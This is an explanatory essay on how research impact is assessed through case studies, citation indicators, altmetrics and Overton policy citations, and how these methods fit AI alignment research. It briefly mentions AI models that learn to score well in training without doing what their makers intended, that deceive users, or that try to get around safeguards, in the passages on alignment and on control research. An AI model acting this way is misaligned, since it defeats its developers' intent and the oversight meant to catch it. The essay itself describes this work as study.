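# Research Impact Assessment Methods and Their Use for AI Alignment Research

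## What research impact assessment is and why alignment research is hard to assess

Research impact assessment is the systematic study of the effects of research, within science and beyond it. Assessors study whether a grant, a laboratory or a national programme changed things such as other scientists' work, government policy, hospital routines, or people's health or income. Their tools include citation counts (how often later papers refer to an earlier one), surveys, interviews, written case studies, expert panels and economic estimates. According to the *ISRIA statement* (Adam, Ovseiko and colleagues, 2018), a set of guidelines that grew out of an international school for practitioners, early analysts looked mostly at publications, citations and grants. Funders became interested in effects outside universities more recently.

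Governments, funding agencies, charities and universities carry out such assessments. European Union law requires an evaluation of each of the Union's large research programmes. In the United States, the National Science Foundation judges proposals on "broader impacts" as well as intellectual merit. Dutch universities and funders share a protocol that includes relevance to society among its three main criteria. Within Europe, the practice is most developed in the United Kingdom, where the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national review of university research, has scored effects outside academia since 2014. *Measuring research* (Guthrie, Wamae and colleagues, 2013), a guide for the policy institute RAND, attributes the growing demand for assessment to tight public budgets and pressure on governments to account for their spending.

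### Four purposes

Adam and colleagues sort the reasons for assessing research under four headings.

- Advocacy means making the case for research to the public or to whoever controls the budget. The usual tool is an economic estimate of what the money returned in growth, jobs, tax revenue or health.
- Accountability means showing taxpayers and donors what their money bought. Australia's national evaluation of university research, Excellence in Research for Australia, has this as a main aim.
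- Analysis means finding out how research comes to have effects, so that the next programme can do better. In the "Retrosight" studies, for instance, researchers wrote detailed case histories of health research over 10 to 20 years. One lesson was that it helps to involve people outside academia while the research is still going on.
- Allocation means deciding who gets money. Effects outside academia carried a weight of 20% in the 2014 REF, which guides the distribution of about £1.6 billion a year, so roughly £320 million a year depended on them.

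A method can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. A good case study is close to ideal for advocacy, because a minister can read it in five minutes and remember it. It also suits analysis, because its detail shows how a finding spread. It is less suited to allocation, because if forty departments each write up their best success, the funder learns very little about the rest of their work. Adam and colleagues add that case studies are expensive, burdensome and open to the charge of subjectivity. Britain nevertheless uses case studies, scored by panels, to allocate money. Citation counts are tempting for allocation because they cost little to collect and are comparable across thousands of papers, but a funder can learn little from them about effects outside academia. And once careers depend on citation counts, people try to raise their own, for example by citing themselves.

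Kwan and colleagues asked lead researchers about 205 projects supported by one health research fund in Hong Kong, and between a third and a half claimed an effect on policy, practice or health services. The answers were useful for analysing what goes along with impact, since researchers who kept in touch with likely users and sat on policy committees reported wider effects. But Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues (2016) point out in *Research impact* that the study relied entirely on what researchers reported about themselves. Funders should not use such reports to decide the next year's grants, because all the evidence would come from people who stand to gain.

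How much proof an assessor needs also varies with the purpose. According to the website Research to Action's summary of RAND's advice, assessors need to be careful about whose research caused what when the purpose is accountability or allocation, but when it is advocacy, it matters less that other people also contributed to the result. RAND concludes that "there is no silver bullet" and that the purpose of an assessment should determine its design.

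### The basic concepts in one drug trial

Suppose a hospital team tests a new breast cancer drug on several thousand women, and the women who take it relapse less often. The team publishes a paper, which is the output of the research. A national committee reads the paper and recommends the drug, and doctors begin to prescribe it. This change in practice is the outcome. Some women live who would otherwise have died, and this final benefit is the impact. Impact can also be harmful, for example if the drug has a side effect that the trial was too short to detect. Not all funders define these terms the same way. The 2014 REF defined impact as "any effect on, change or benefit to" the economy, society, health and several other things beyond academia, so a new treatment guideline counted as impact.

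Real trials sometimes follow this path. Greenhalgh and colleagues review one application in which Montague and Valentim, in 2010, traced the effects of a large randomised trial of a breast cancer treatment. Their findings suggested that the published trial led directly to changes in clinical practice, and then to less illness and fewer deaths. In public policy and social science, the path is usually much less direct, because officials more often take general ideas from research, or cite it to justify a decision, than apply a particular finding.

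Deaths take years to show up in statistics, so assessors often use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. One example is the number of guidelines that cite a drug trial. Greenhalgh and Fahy read all 162 impact case studies submitted to the REF panel on public health and health services research. Most described effects like guideline citations, which are easy to verify but at least one step removed from people's health. Guideline citations are a good proxy for lives saved only if doctors follow the guidelines and the drug works as well in ordinary hospitals as it did in the trial.

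Suppose the drug prevents 100 deaths a year, and a second team was running much the same trial two years behind the first. Without the first trial, patients would have got the drug two years later, so the first trial prevented about 200 deaths in total, however long doctors go on prescribing the drug. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the research, or without the funding. Nobody can observe it, so an assessor has to estimate it, perhaps from a record of what other groups were working on at the time or from a comparison with similar projects that got no money.

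Assessors must also decide what credit the trial deserves. Chemists made the molecule, earlier laboratory work suggested the target, and a screening programme may have been finding tumours sooner in the same years. Attribution means crediting an effect to one cause, such as claiming that this trial saved these 200 lives. To defend this claim, the assessor has to separate the trial's effect from everything else, and in economic models the trial's share often depends on somebody's judgement. Contribution means only that the research was one of several causes. Ordinary evidence can support it, such as the committee citing the paper and prescriptions rising afterwards.

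The evidence often supports only the weaker claim. Meagher and colleagues, quoted by Greenhalgh and colleagues, studied psychology projects funded by a British research council and found it extremely difficult in most cases to tie an impact to one project's findings. It was often more feasible to tie an impact to a researcher's whole body of work, because users had noticed the depth and credibility of that body of work.

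### Alignment research

Alignment research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliably act as intended and to prevent serious harm from them. It exists because engineers train modern AI models instead of programming their behaviour line by line. Training works in part by rewarding outputs that score well, and a model can learn to score well without doing what its makers wanted. Some alignment researchers look for ways to supervise models on tasks too hard for a person to check unaided. Others try to understand what happens inside a model (interpretability), deliberately provoke bad behaviour before a model's release (red teaming), or build deliberately faulty models to study the faults. The field grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and until quite recently most academics dismissed it as fringe, as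 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* recounts. AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind now do a growing share of the work, and non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research also contribute.

An assessor who brings the drug-trial methods to this field runs into trouble in several places.

#### A small field

The number of alignment researchers depends on what counts as alignment research. In June 2026, *PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, listed only a handful of groups that work directly on aligning superintelligent AI, systems far more capable than people. A commenter objected that work on today's models should count too, and put the total at "a few hundred people". Technical AI safety, a wider category, had very roughly 600 full-time positions in 2025, but this estimate is based partly on team web pages and guesswork and could well be too low.

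Small samples are a problem because most research projects have little effect outside academia and a few have a lot. When Donovan and colleagues surveyed 242 researchers funded by Australia's National Breast Cancer Foundation, about 10% reported a change in policy. At the same rate, a funder of alignment research with 40 finished grants should expect four to change policy, but luck could easily put the count anywhere from one to eight. A programme twice as good would average eight. The field is therefore too small to provide an adequate sample, and a funder with 40 grants often could not tell the two programmes apart.

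#### A fast one

Companies now release AI models every few weeks. *AI #195* (Zvi, 19 November 2026) covered new ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world".

Research assessment works on a longer timescale than AI development. The REF takes place about every seven years, and in 2014 universities could claim credit for effects that occurred between 2008 and 2013, from research dating back to 1993. Assessors like to wait because effects take time to appear. In the Australian survey, 29% of the researchers expected to change policy, nearly three times as many as had done so, and many of the projects had only just finished. But an assessor who looked back ten years from the end of 2026 would be looking at research from 2016, before Google introduced the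 transformer, the design behind today's language models, and before OpenAI built the first GPT on it. AI therefore changes too fast for assessments that depend on elapsed time, because the systems that the research was about may be gone by the time a slow effect is visible.

Delay is less of a problem for assessing outcomes than for assessing impact. A company can put a new training technique into its next model within months, whereas a drug may need a decade to reach patients, so an assessor may see a change in practice quite early. It takes longer to find out whether the change did any good.

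#### Work outside the journals

Hobbhahn estimates that even the fastest conferences take around three months to publish a paper. Many alignment researchers skip conferences and instead post papers on arXiv, a server for work that has not yet been peer reviewed, or write directly for LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote about why researchers outside academia say they do this. Their reasons included that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy.

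Anyone can read forum posts, but much of the work inside companies is not public. Around 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI began to restrict what their staff could publish, according to Transformer. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who closely reviewed drafts, mostly for how they would look. Researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish sometimes wondered why they should start the project at all.

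Assessment requires access to the research, and an outside assessor cannot count, read or send to a reviewer what a company keeps private. What companies do publish is probably skewed too. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. If that is right, the published papers are not representative of the work, and even an assessor who reads all of them will get a wrong picture of it.

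#### Harm that does not happen

Montague and Valentim could check whether deaths fell after the breast cancer trial because women were dying of the disease before it and hospitals recorded the deaths. The gravest harm that alignment researchers worry about, people losing control of very capable AI systems, has not happened. If their work succeeds, it never will, so the number of such events will be zero both before and after the research.

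Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% a year, and good alignment research would cut it to 1%. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is about 82% without the research (0.98^10) and about 90% with it (0.99^10). Ten years without a disaster are likely either way, so they are very weak evidence that the research had any effect, even though it halved the annual risk. Research that aims to prevent a disaster therefore doesn't meet the requirement of an observable outcome, and its assessment depends entirely on the counterfactual. Assessors can count the smaller failures of AI systems that do occur, but they then have to show that fewer small failures mean a lower chance of a large one.

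#### Disagreement about the sign

Experts also disagree about whether some alignment work helps or harms. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes two camps. One thinks work on today's models speeds up AI companies without making superintelligence any safer. The other thinks this work teaches lessons that may carry over, and that it will at least let people use somewhat more advanced AI safely. *Position*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, raises a separate concern that censors could also use methods for preventing harmful output. An assessor could therefore establish that a piece of alignment research had a large effect and still not know whether to count it as a benefit or a harm.

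## Counting papers and citations

Researchers normally cite the earlier papers they use, and databases such as Scopus and Google Scholar collect those citations. An assessor can therefore see within minutes, without asking the authors, how much attention a paper has had from other researchers. This makes citations good evidence about whether other scientists use a result, which is the first step after output.

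### How the indicators work

The simplest indicator is the raw citation count, which varies widely between papers. HEFCE, the council that then funded English universities, analysed 148,755 works submitted to the 2014 REF in its statistical supplement to *The Metric Tide* (2015). The average was 15.7 citations, but the median was 4 and the maximum 2,656, so one famous paper can raise a whole department's average. Older papers have also had longer to collect citations, and authors in some fields cite much more than in others, so raw counts are only comparable between papers of similar age and subject.

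A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4. The index favours long, steady careers because it can never exceed the number of papers. An alignment researcher with three papers cited 1,000 times each would have an h-index of 3.

The field-normalised citation score corrects for age and subject:

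score = c / e

Here c is the paper's citation count and e is the average count for papers of the same field, year and type. A score of 1 is average, and a score of 2 means twice the average.

One very popular paper can distort e. Take a field of five papers with 0, 1, 3, 6 and 90 citations. The average is 20, so the paper with 6 citations scores 0.3, although it is the second most cited of the five. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, avoid this by taking logarithms first:

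score = ln(1 + c) / (average of ln(1 + c) across the field)

By this formula the same paper scores 1.14, slightly above average, which seems fairer.

The top-10% share is the proportion of a group's papers that rank among the most-cited tenth of their field and year. A typical group should have 10%. If 8 of a laboratory's 40 papers make the top tenth, its share is 20%, twice the expected figure. A paper with 5,000 citations counts the same as one that barely reaches the top tenth. This keeps a single highly cited paper from dominating the indicator, but it also discards useful information in a field where a few papers may matter far more than the rest.

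### The same paper in two fields

Suppose an alignment paper has 22 citations. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, publishes averages that can serve as e. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers 2018 to 2023, the average AI safety article had 28 citations and the average AI article had 16. An assessor who files the paper under machine learning, and uses the AI average, gets 22/16, or about 1.4. The paper looks strong. An assessor who files it under AI safety gets 22/28, or about 0.8, and the paper looks weak. (Both averages pool several years. A proper score would use only articles from the paper's own year.)

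The choice of comparison field matters even more for a funder. An average safety article scores 1.75 when compared with AI as a whole, so a funder who picked safety projects at random would appear to be excellent at choosing them.

Comparing the paper with other safety papers removes this advantage, but the score then depends on how the field is defined. ETO defines it broadly, including bias, explainability and robustness to malicious inputs. A theoretical alignment paper would be compared with work on these subjects, which may have many more readers. Thelwall and colleagues describe a similar problem in Scopus, which lists a large acoustics journal under both physics and the humanities. The journal's engineering articles raise the humanities average, so genuine humanities papers get lower scores.

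A field's average also changes over time. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, an earlier analysis covering 2017 to 2022, put the average for safety at 33 and the average for AI at the same 16. Measured against 33, the paper with 22 citations would score only 0.67. The safety average probably fell from 33 to 28 because many new safety articles were published in 2023 and had had little time to collect citations.

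In practice, the database's categories often determine which papers are compared. ETO points out that the leading research repositories have no category for AI safety, so alignment papers tend to be compared with a group against which their citation counts look high.

### How well citations agree with expert judgement

The REF provides a separate judgement of quality against which citation counts can be tested. Panels of academics give each work up to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. HEFCE compared these stars with 15 indicators. The table shows some of the results for raw citation counts, for papers from 2008, which had had the most time to collect citations. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the papers by citations gave the same order as the panel's ranking, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. For the last two columns, HEFCE used 41 citations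 as the cutoff for predicting four stars.

| Discipline | Correlation with panel scores | Papers above the cutoff that got four stars | Four-star papers that were above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.68 | 49% | 93% |
| Physics | 0.61 | 51% | 87% |
| Computer science | 0.48 | 70% | 33% |
| Economics | 0.33 | 79% | 17% |
| Mathematics | 0.29 | 49% | 21% |
| Philosophy | −0.09 | 0% | 0% |

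If alignment research is like the rest of computer science, a funder who shortlists papers by citations will pick mostly good papers but miss two-thirds of the good ones. Some alignment research is closer to mathematics or philosophy, where citations are a worse guide.

Across all disciplines, the correlation was weaker for newer papers, at 0.38 for those from 2008 but only 0.15 for those from 2013, the most recent year studied. This is a problem for assessing alignment research, because funders usually want to know about work from the last year or two.

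HEFCE did this analysis for an independent, government-commissioned review. The review's main report, *The Metric Tide* (Wilsdon, Allen and colleagues, 2015), concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant" expert judgement. In *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, Traag and Waltman (2018) objected to the statistical part of the argument because HEFCE had compared single papers, while the REF distributes money to universities. Across a whole department, over-cited papers tend to balance under-cited ones, and most earlier studies of departments had found correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 between citations and peer review in fields suited to citation analysis. Reviewers also disagree among themselves, so nobody should expect citations to match their judgements perfectly. In physics, clinical medicine and public health, Traag and Waltman found that citations agreed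 with peer review about as well as peer review agreed with itself.

The argument that errors cancel out across many papers is convincing for a physics department with several hundred papers, but much less helpful for an alignment group with twelve, where the errors may not cancel out.

The panels may sometimes be the ones that are wrong. *Evaluating research assessment* (Dix, 2016) used citation data to check the results of the 2014 computing panel, on which Dix had sat. It found substantial bias between theoretical and applied areas, between older and newer universities, and by gender.

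Thelwall and colleagues repeated the comparison with 87,739 articles from the 2021 REF. The correlation was positive in all 34 fields, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. Every field had at least one article among its 25 most cited that received fewer than four stars, so even a very high count doesn't guarantee quality. Some papers are cited often because they are wrong, such as the article that linked the MMR vaccine to autism. Academics submit what they think is their best work to the REF, so citations might be better or worse at separating good papers from poor ones in a broader sample.

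The review's successor, *Harnessing the Metric Tide* (Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon, 2022), again advised against a REF based only on metrics. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Avoid all-metric approach to REF’, says review* (2022), supporters of citations believed that using them would cut costs and produce almost the same league tables and allocations in many subjects. Curry and colleagues accepted that better analysis might create more uses for metrics. But they thought a citation-led REF was unlikely to meet the needs of universities and the government, and that no available indicator could replace the impact case studies.

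All of these correlations are with academics' judgments of quality. A paper can be original and rigorous without changing how any company trains its models, so even a perfect correlation with panel scores would not show whether highly cited alignment papers make AI systems safer.

### The reform statements

Many academics think universities and funders rely too much on paper and citation counts. In a 2018 progress report, the UK Forum for Responsible Research Metrics named three main frameworks for reform: the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), the Leiden Manifesto and *The Metric Tide*.

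DORA, from 2013, is mainly a protest against using the journal impact factor to judge individual papers or researchers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations to its recent articles. Wilsdon and colleagues noted that more than 570 organisations and 12,300 individuals had signed DORA by July 2015, including only three British universities.

HEFCE's data show why people are tempted to judge a paper by its journal. In economics, a ranking of journals predicted the panel's scores much better (a correlation of 0.75) than the papers' own citations did (0.33). This could mean that economics journals are good at selecting papers, or that the journals' names impressed the panel. Alignment researchers also judge papers by where they appear when they treat acceptance at a famous conference as proof that a paper is good.

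The Leiden Manifesto, which Hicks, Wouters and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2015, lists ten principles for using metrics. One is to allow for differences between fields in how people publish and cite. The most recent effort is the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, which the European Commission finalised in July 2022 and the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) now looks after. More than 350 organisations had pledged to follow it by the time the University of Manchester produced *Responsible research metrics?*, its guide for staff. Gadd, Wilsdon and Curry highlight one of the agreement's four core commitments, which is to keep university rankings out of the assessment of researchers.

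These statements still allow experts to consider citation counts as one piece of evidence. Supporters of the statements mostly object to using counts instead of reading the work.

### What happened in Italy

Another objection to citation targets is that people adapt to them. After a 2010 reform in Italy, academics who wanted a professorship first had to obtain a national qualification. In the sciences and engineering, candidates had to pass thresholds on at least two of three numbers: journal articles, citations and the h-index. At first, each threshold was the median among people who already held the rank. Self-citations counted, so candidates could raise two of the three numbers by citing themselves.

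Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect in national figures. Counting self-citations alone would miss "citation clubs", whose members agree to cite each other. They therefore measured what they call inwardness:

inwardness = 100 × S / C

C is the number of citations to a country's papers, and S is the number of those citations that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. If Italian papers receive 1,000 citations and 300 of them come from papers with an Italian author, Italy's inwardness is 30%.

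They compared Italy with ten other rich countries. From 2000 to 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, close to the average of 1.2. From 2008 to 2016, it rose by 8.3 points, while the average was 4.0 and the next-largest rise, in Germany, was 5.5. Italy ranked sixth in the group in 2000 and second in 2016, behind the United States.

International collaboration can also raise inwardness, because a paper with Italian and French authors counts as domestic for both countries. Baccini and colleagues considered this and other explanations, but concluded that the pattern strongly suggested strategic citing. In reply, *The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes the rise and credits the evaluations with increasing the impact of Italian research.

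*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019* (2023) found that the share of domestic citations had fallen in most of the 50 countries it compared, whereas Baccini and colleagues had found a rise in all eleven countries they studied. The later study counted citations over a fixed two years. Baccini and colleagues used totals as they stood in 2018, so their newer papers had had less time to collect citations. If researchers in the same country tend to cite a paper first, newer papers will have a higher share of domestic citations in every country. That could explain the general rise, but not why Italy's was twice the average.

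Evidence about individuals supports this. In *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021) studied more than 15,000 Italian professors. Self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average after the new rules, controlling for how much the professors published, how many co-authors they had and how specialised they were. The size of the rise depended on how much a professor stood to gain.

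A target of this kind would be easy to game in alignment research, because the field is small. If a group publishes ten papers a year and each one cites all ten from the year before, each of the earlier papers gains 10 citations. That adds 0.36 to its score if the field's average is 28. This can happen without any dishonesty, since researchers who build on their own work have good reason to cite it.

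### What the counts find

ETO estimates that researchers released about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023. The yearly number grew by 312% over the period, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research. To get these figures, ETO's staff labelled a sample of articles and used it to develop a classifier, which sorted the rest. ETO warns that the classifier makes mistakes and that the numbers are estimates.

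A narrower count from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with work on fairness, truthfulness and explainability classed separately from safety. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with that year's NeurIPS still to come).

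Safety papers made up just under 1% of the papers accepted at the three conferences between 2019 and 2023, less than half of ETO's figure for nearly the same years. The two counts cover different venues, but ETO's wider definition probably explains much of the gap. Assessors should therefore be suspicious of any claim about the field's size that doesn't define the field.

A funder could also easily claim too much credit for the growth in conference papers. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of the 954 papers with available text in 2026. Most of the new papers came from researchers outside dedicated safety organisations. Those organisations may have inspired some of the newcomers, but the count provides no evidence either way.

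Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers. Only 9 papers were about control (safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get around them), and only 5 were about model organisms (deliberately faulty models). The last two counts understate the work on those topics. Each paper got only one label, so some control research may be among the 53 papers on monitoring, and much of the research on both topics appears outside the main conferences.

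In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, to build a network in which two researchers are linked if they wrote a paper together. About 83% of the links were between researchers in the same community. Five steps through the network were enough to connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random.

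They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, and concluded that contact depends on a few people. This conclusion is less convincing, because the figure was still 53% when the community labels were random. A few well-connected authors would lie on most of the paths in this network even without a divide.

The divide matters for citation scores because ETO's definition of safety research includes research on bias, much of which comes from the ethics community. An average citation score under that definition combines two groups that rarely work together and may have different citing habits. Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship instead of citations because they considered citations a noisy signal, so their results do not show how often the groups cite each other.

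### What the counts miss

Citation databases can miss some of the influence of alignment research. Forum posts, company reports and internal documents may have no database entry to which citations can attach. If other researchers use a paper only in such documents, its citation count doesn't reflect that use. Attention on forums therefore has to be counted separately.

HEFCE had the same difficulty with the REF. It could match 99% of works in clinical medicine to the citation data and 91% in computer science, but only 17% in classics. Even in well-covered subjects, unmatched works earned four stars at a different rate from matched ones. HEFCE therefore warned against assuming that works without data are of the same quality as works with data. The warning is more important for alignment research, where companies decide what outsiders may see. A company might use an unpublished monitoring method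 on every model it releases, and the method would have no citations.

Definitions also exclude some published work. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas and is less likely to count articles that mainly reframe a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that set out five problems for the field to work on, might not count as safety research under these rules, even though Roytburg and Miller treat it as the start of the technical research agenda.

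### AI-assisted writing

All these indicators rest on the assumption that a paper takes some effort to write. That assumption is weaker now that researchers can use AI to draft a paper with much less work.

The number of papers a group produces is now weaker evidence of how much research it has done. Thin papers written with AI can also raise the citation scores of other papers when those scores are relative to the field. Suppose a field has 100 papers with an average of 28 citations, and people use AI to add 100 thin papers that get 2 citations each. The average falls to 15, so a paper with 22 citations goes from 0.8 times the average to about 1.5 times. The top tenth grows from 10 papers to 20, so it now includes a paper in 15th place.

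Thin papers also add to the citation counts of earlier work. If 100 thin papers each cite 30 earlier papers, they add 3,000 citations. Authors tend to cite well-known work, so many of these citations would probably go to papers that were already famous. An assessor can reduce the problem by counting only papers from selective conferences and the citations between them, but would then miss the preprints and reports in which alignment researchers publish much of their work.

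## Counting mentions in forums, news, social media and policy documents

Altmetrics are counts of mentions of research outside journals, for example in newspapers, blogs, social media, Wikipedia and policy documents. Companies collect them by searching the web for links and references to papers. The first counts are available within days of a paper's release, whereas citations take months or years to build up. This speed is attractive in a field that moves as fast as alignment research.

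### How an attention score works

The best-known composite is the Altmetric Attention Score, a weighted sum of the mentions that the company Altmetric finds. Cambridge University Press' *A Guide to Altmetric* lists default weights of 8 points for a news story, 5 for a blog post, 3 for a policy document, 1 for a tweet and 0.25 for a post on Facebook or Reddit. The reasoning is that an average newspaper story brings a paper more attention than an average tweet. Wikipedia adds 3 points however many of its pages mention the paper, because Altmetric wanted to stop researchers from raising their scores by adding references to their own work. Policy documents count once per source, so five reports from one ministry add only 3 points.

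Suppose an alignment paper gets the following mentions, and each post on X (formerly Twitter) counts for 0.25 points.

| Mentions | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 news stories | 8 each | 16 |
| 1 blog post | 5 | 5 |
| 3 Wikipedia pages | 3 in total | 3 |
| 1 government report | 3 | 3 |
| 40 posts on X | 0.25 each | 10 |
| Total | | 37 |

If each post on X counted for a full point, the score would be 67. The real weight is somewhere in this range and depends partly on who is posting. For instance, Altmetric gives extra weight to a post by a doctor whom other doctors follow.

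Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the scores. *Unpacking The Altmetric Black Box* (Davis, 2021) describes a medical article with one blog mention and 25 tweets. Its score should have been about 11 at 0.25 points per tweet, or 30 at one point per tweet. Altmetric displayed 25, which implies an average of 0.8 points per tweet. Altmetric's chief operating officer replied that 0.25 was the most common weight, and that users should look at the underlying mentions instead of treating the score as a sign of quality or value. Altmetric's owner, Digital Science, was less careful about that distinction when it announced the addition of podcasts to the score under the title *Podcasts now count towards research impact in world first for Altmetric* (2025).

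### Attention, use and quality

A mention can be evidence of attention (somebody noticed the research), of use (somebody relied on it) or of quality (the research is sound). Suppose a team designs a test of whether AI models deceive their users. A newspaper story about the test is evidence of attention. If a government institute starts running the test on new models, it is using the research. If other researchers repeat the test and get the same result, that is evidence of quality.

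These three often don't go together. A hundred newspapers can report an alarming result that turns out to depend on one badly worded prompt, and a dull but reliable monitoring tool may never make the news. The attention score combines all three. Under the default weights, one news story (8 points) counts for more than reports from two different governments (6 points).

### How well the counts agree with expert judgement

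The REF panels' scores can be used to test altmetrics as well as citations. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023), in *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality?*, compared altmetrics with the quality scores of more than 67,000 journal articles from 2014 to 2018, in 34 fields. In most fields the best altmetric was the number of readers on Mendeley, a program in which researchers save papers. Its correlation with quality was above 0.5 in three fields. Tweets and news stories each reached a correlation of 0.3 in eight fields, although news stories were generally weaker, and blogs reached 0.3 in five. Citations correlated with quality more strongly than any of these altmetrics.

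These results are stronger than earlier ones. *Do altmetrics correlate with the quality of papers?* (2017) reports that overall correlations with the 2014 panels' quality scores were only 0.19 for Mendeley and 0.07 for Twitter. Even a strong result for Mendeley would be of limited interest here, because most of its users are academics, so its reader counts are more like early citations than evidence of use outside universities.

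Bornmann, Haunschild and Adams (2018), in *Do altmetrics assess societal impact in a comparable way to case studies?*, tested more directly whether altmetrics measure impact. For the 2014 REF, universities submitted some papers as examples of good research and listed some as the basis for their impact case studies. If altmetrics measure impact, the case-study papers should have more mentions. Bornmann and Haunschild (2019) summarise the results in *Are altmetrics able to measure societal impact*. The comparison covered 120,784 papers submitted as good research and 11,822 case-study papers, with 5,703 in both groups. The case-study papers had significantly more mentions in policy documents and Wikipedia, and somewhat more in the news, but there was almost no difference on Twitter.

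When the researchers compared universities, however, they found only a weak correlation between altmetrics and the panels' impact scores, and concluded that funders should not use altmetrics to measure impact on society. The composite score did even worse in an earlier study of case-study papers, where its correlation with the impact scores was −0.08. An assessor would do better to look at policy citations alone than to combine them with a large number of tweets. Even policy citations are more useful for finding research that may have had an impact than for ranking universities by their impact.

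### What changed at Twitter

Twitter used to supply most of the social media data. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that by June 2021 Altmetric had recorded tweets mentioning 11.3 million papers and Facebook posts mentioning 2.3 million. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the company soon ended the free access that many researchers relied on. Golland, Watteler and colleagues (2026) trace this change through the company's developer policies in *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access*. *RIP Twitter API*, which covers 33,306 studies based on Twitter data, found that the number of such studies grew by about 25% a year until 2022, then stagnated, and fell by 13% in 2024.

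Altmetric kept tracking X, but the share of papers mentioned there fell from about 25% in 2022 to 20% in 2023, according to Kidambi's Altmetric article *Since Twitter became X…*. Many researchers moved to Bluesky. *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump* (Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas, 2025) followed 14,497 papers from seven journals between January 2024 and March 2025. Over the whole period, far more users mentioned the papers on X than on Bluesky. After the US election in November 2024 the numbers were much closer, and Bluesky was ahead for two of the journals. Counts also varied by source, with Altmetric finding Bluesky mentions for 51% of the *Nature* papers and the study's own search finding them for 92%.

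An assessor therefore can't fairly compare the social media counts of a 2021 paper with those of a 2025 paper. The validation studies also used papers from before the change, when most academics who used social media were on one site. Tweets were a moderate sign of quality in some fields then, but they may not be now.

### Policy citations and Overton

Overton is a searchable index of policy documents, launched in 2019. It covers documents written mainly for or by policymakers, including documents from think tanks and charities as well as governments. Its software finds text that looks like a reference and searches for it in Crossref, a registry of the permanent identifiers (DOIs) that publishers give to papers.

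By June 2025 the index held 17.5 million documents, most of them from governments. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found references to research in only 7.7% of the documents. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) found that policy documents had cited about 5% of the papers with DOIs in Scopus. Most papers have a count of zero, which is only weak evidence that nobody used them. A citation also means less in a document with many references, and one document in the index has 14,633.

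*Overton* (Szomszor and Adie, 2022) compared policy citations with the 2014 REF's impact scores. It correlated the share of each department's case studies that got the top score with the share of the underlying papers that ranked in the top tenth of their field and year for policy citations. The correlation was 0.52 in economics, 0.46 in education and 0.27 in computer science. In many other fields, including clinical medicine and politics, it was not statistically significant. Low correlations are to be expected, because many case studies describe impacts unrelated to policy. The company that runs the Overton database funded the study, and Adie works there.

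A check of the index against what researchers had told their funders, covering 67,702 British grants, found a correlation of 0.42 between policy citations and self-reported influence on policy. For mechanical engineering the correlation was 0.98, which is suspiciously high. Few engineering projects reported any influence, so one or two heavily cited projects could account for the high correlation.

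The national funders commissioned a study of all of the more than 6,000 case studies from the 2021 REF. Stevenson, Grant and colleagues (2023) used Overton's data for part of this study, *Data enhancement and analysis of the REF 2021 Impact Case Studies*. According to Overton, they used it to see how the impacts related to the government's economic and industrial strategies. They thought a balanced set of impact metrics would be hard to develop because the routes from research to impact were so varied. Universities now use Overton to find evidence for their own case studies. Bournemouth University's *From research to policy using Overton to evidence and strengthen impact* (2026) announces training for staff who may write a case study, and also recommends Overton for finding consultations that researchers can contribute to. The University of York's *Impact in the Research Excellence Framework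 (REF)* warns staff that policy citations do not prove impact on their own, although they may help to link research to a decision.

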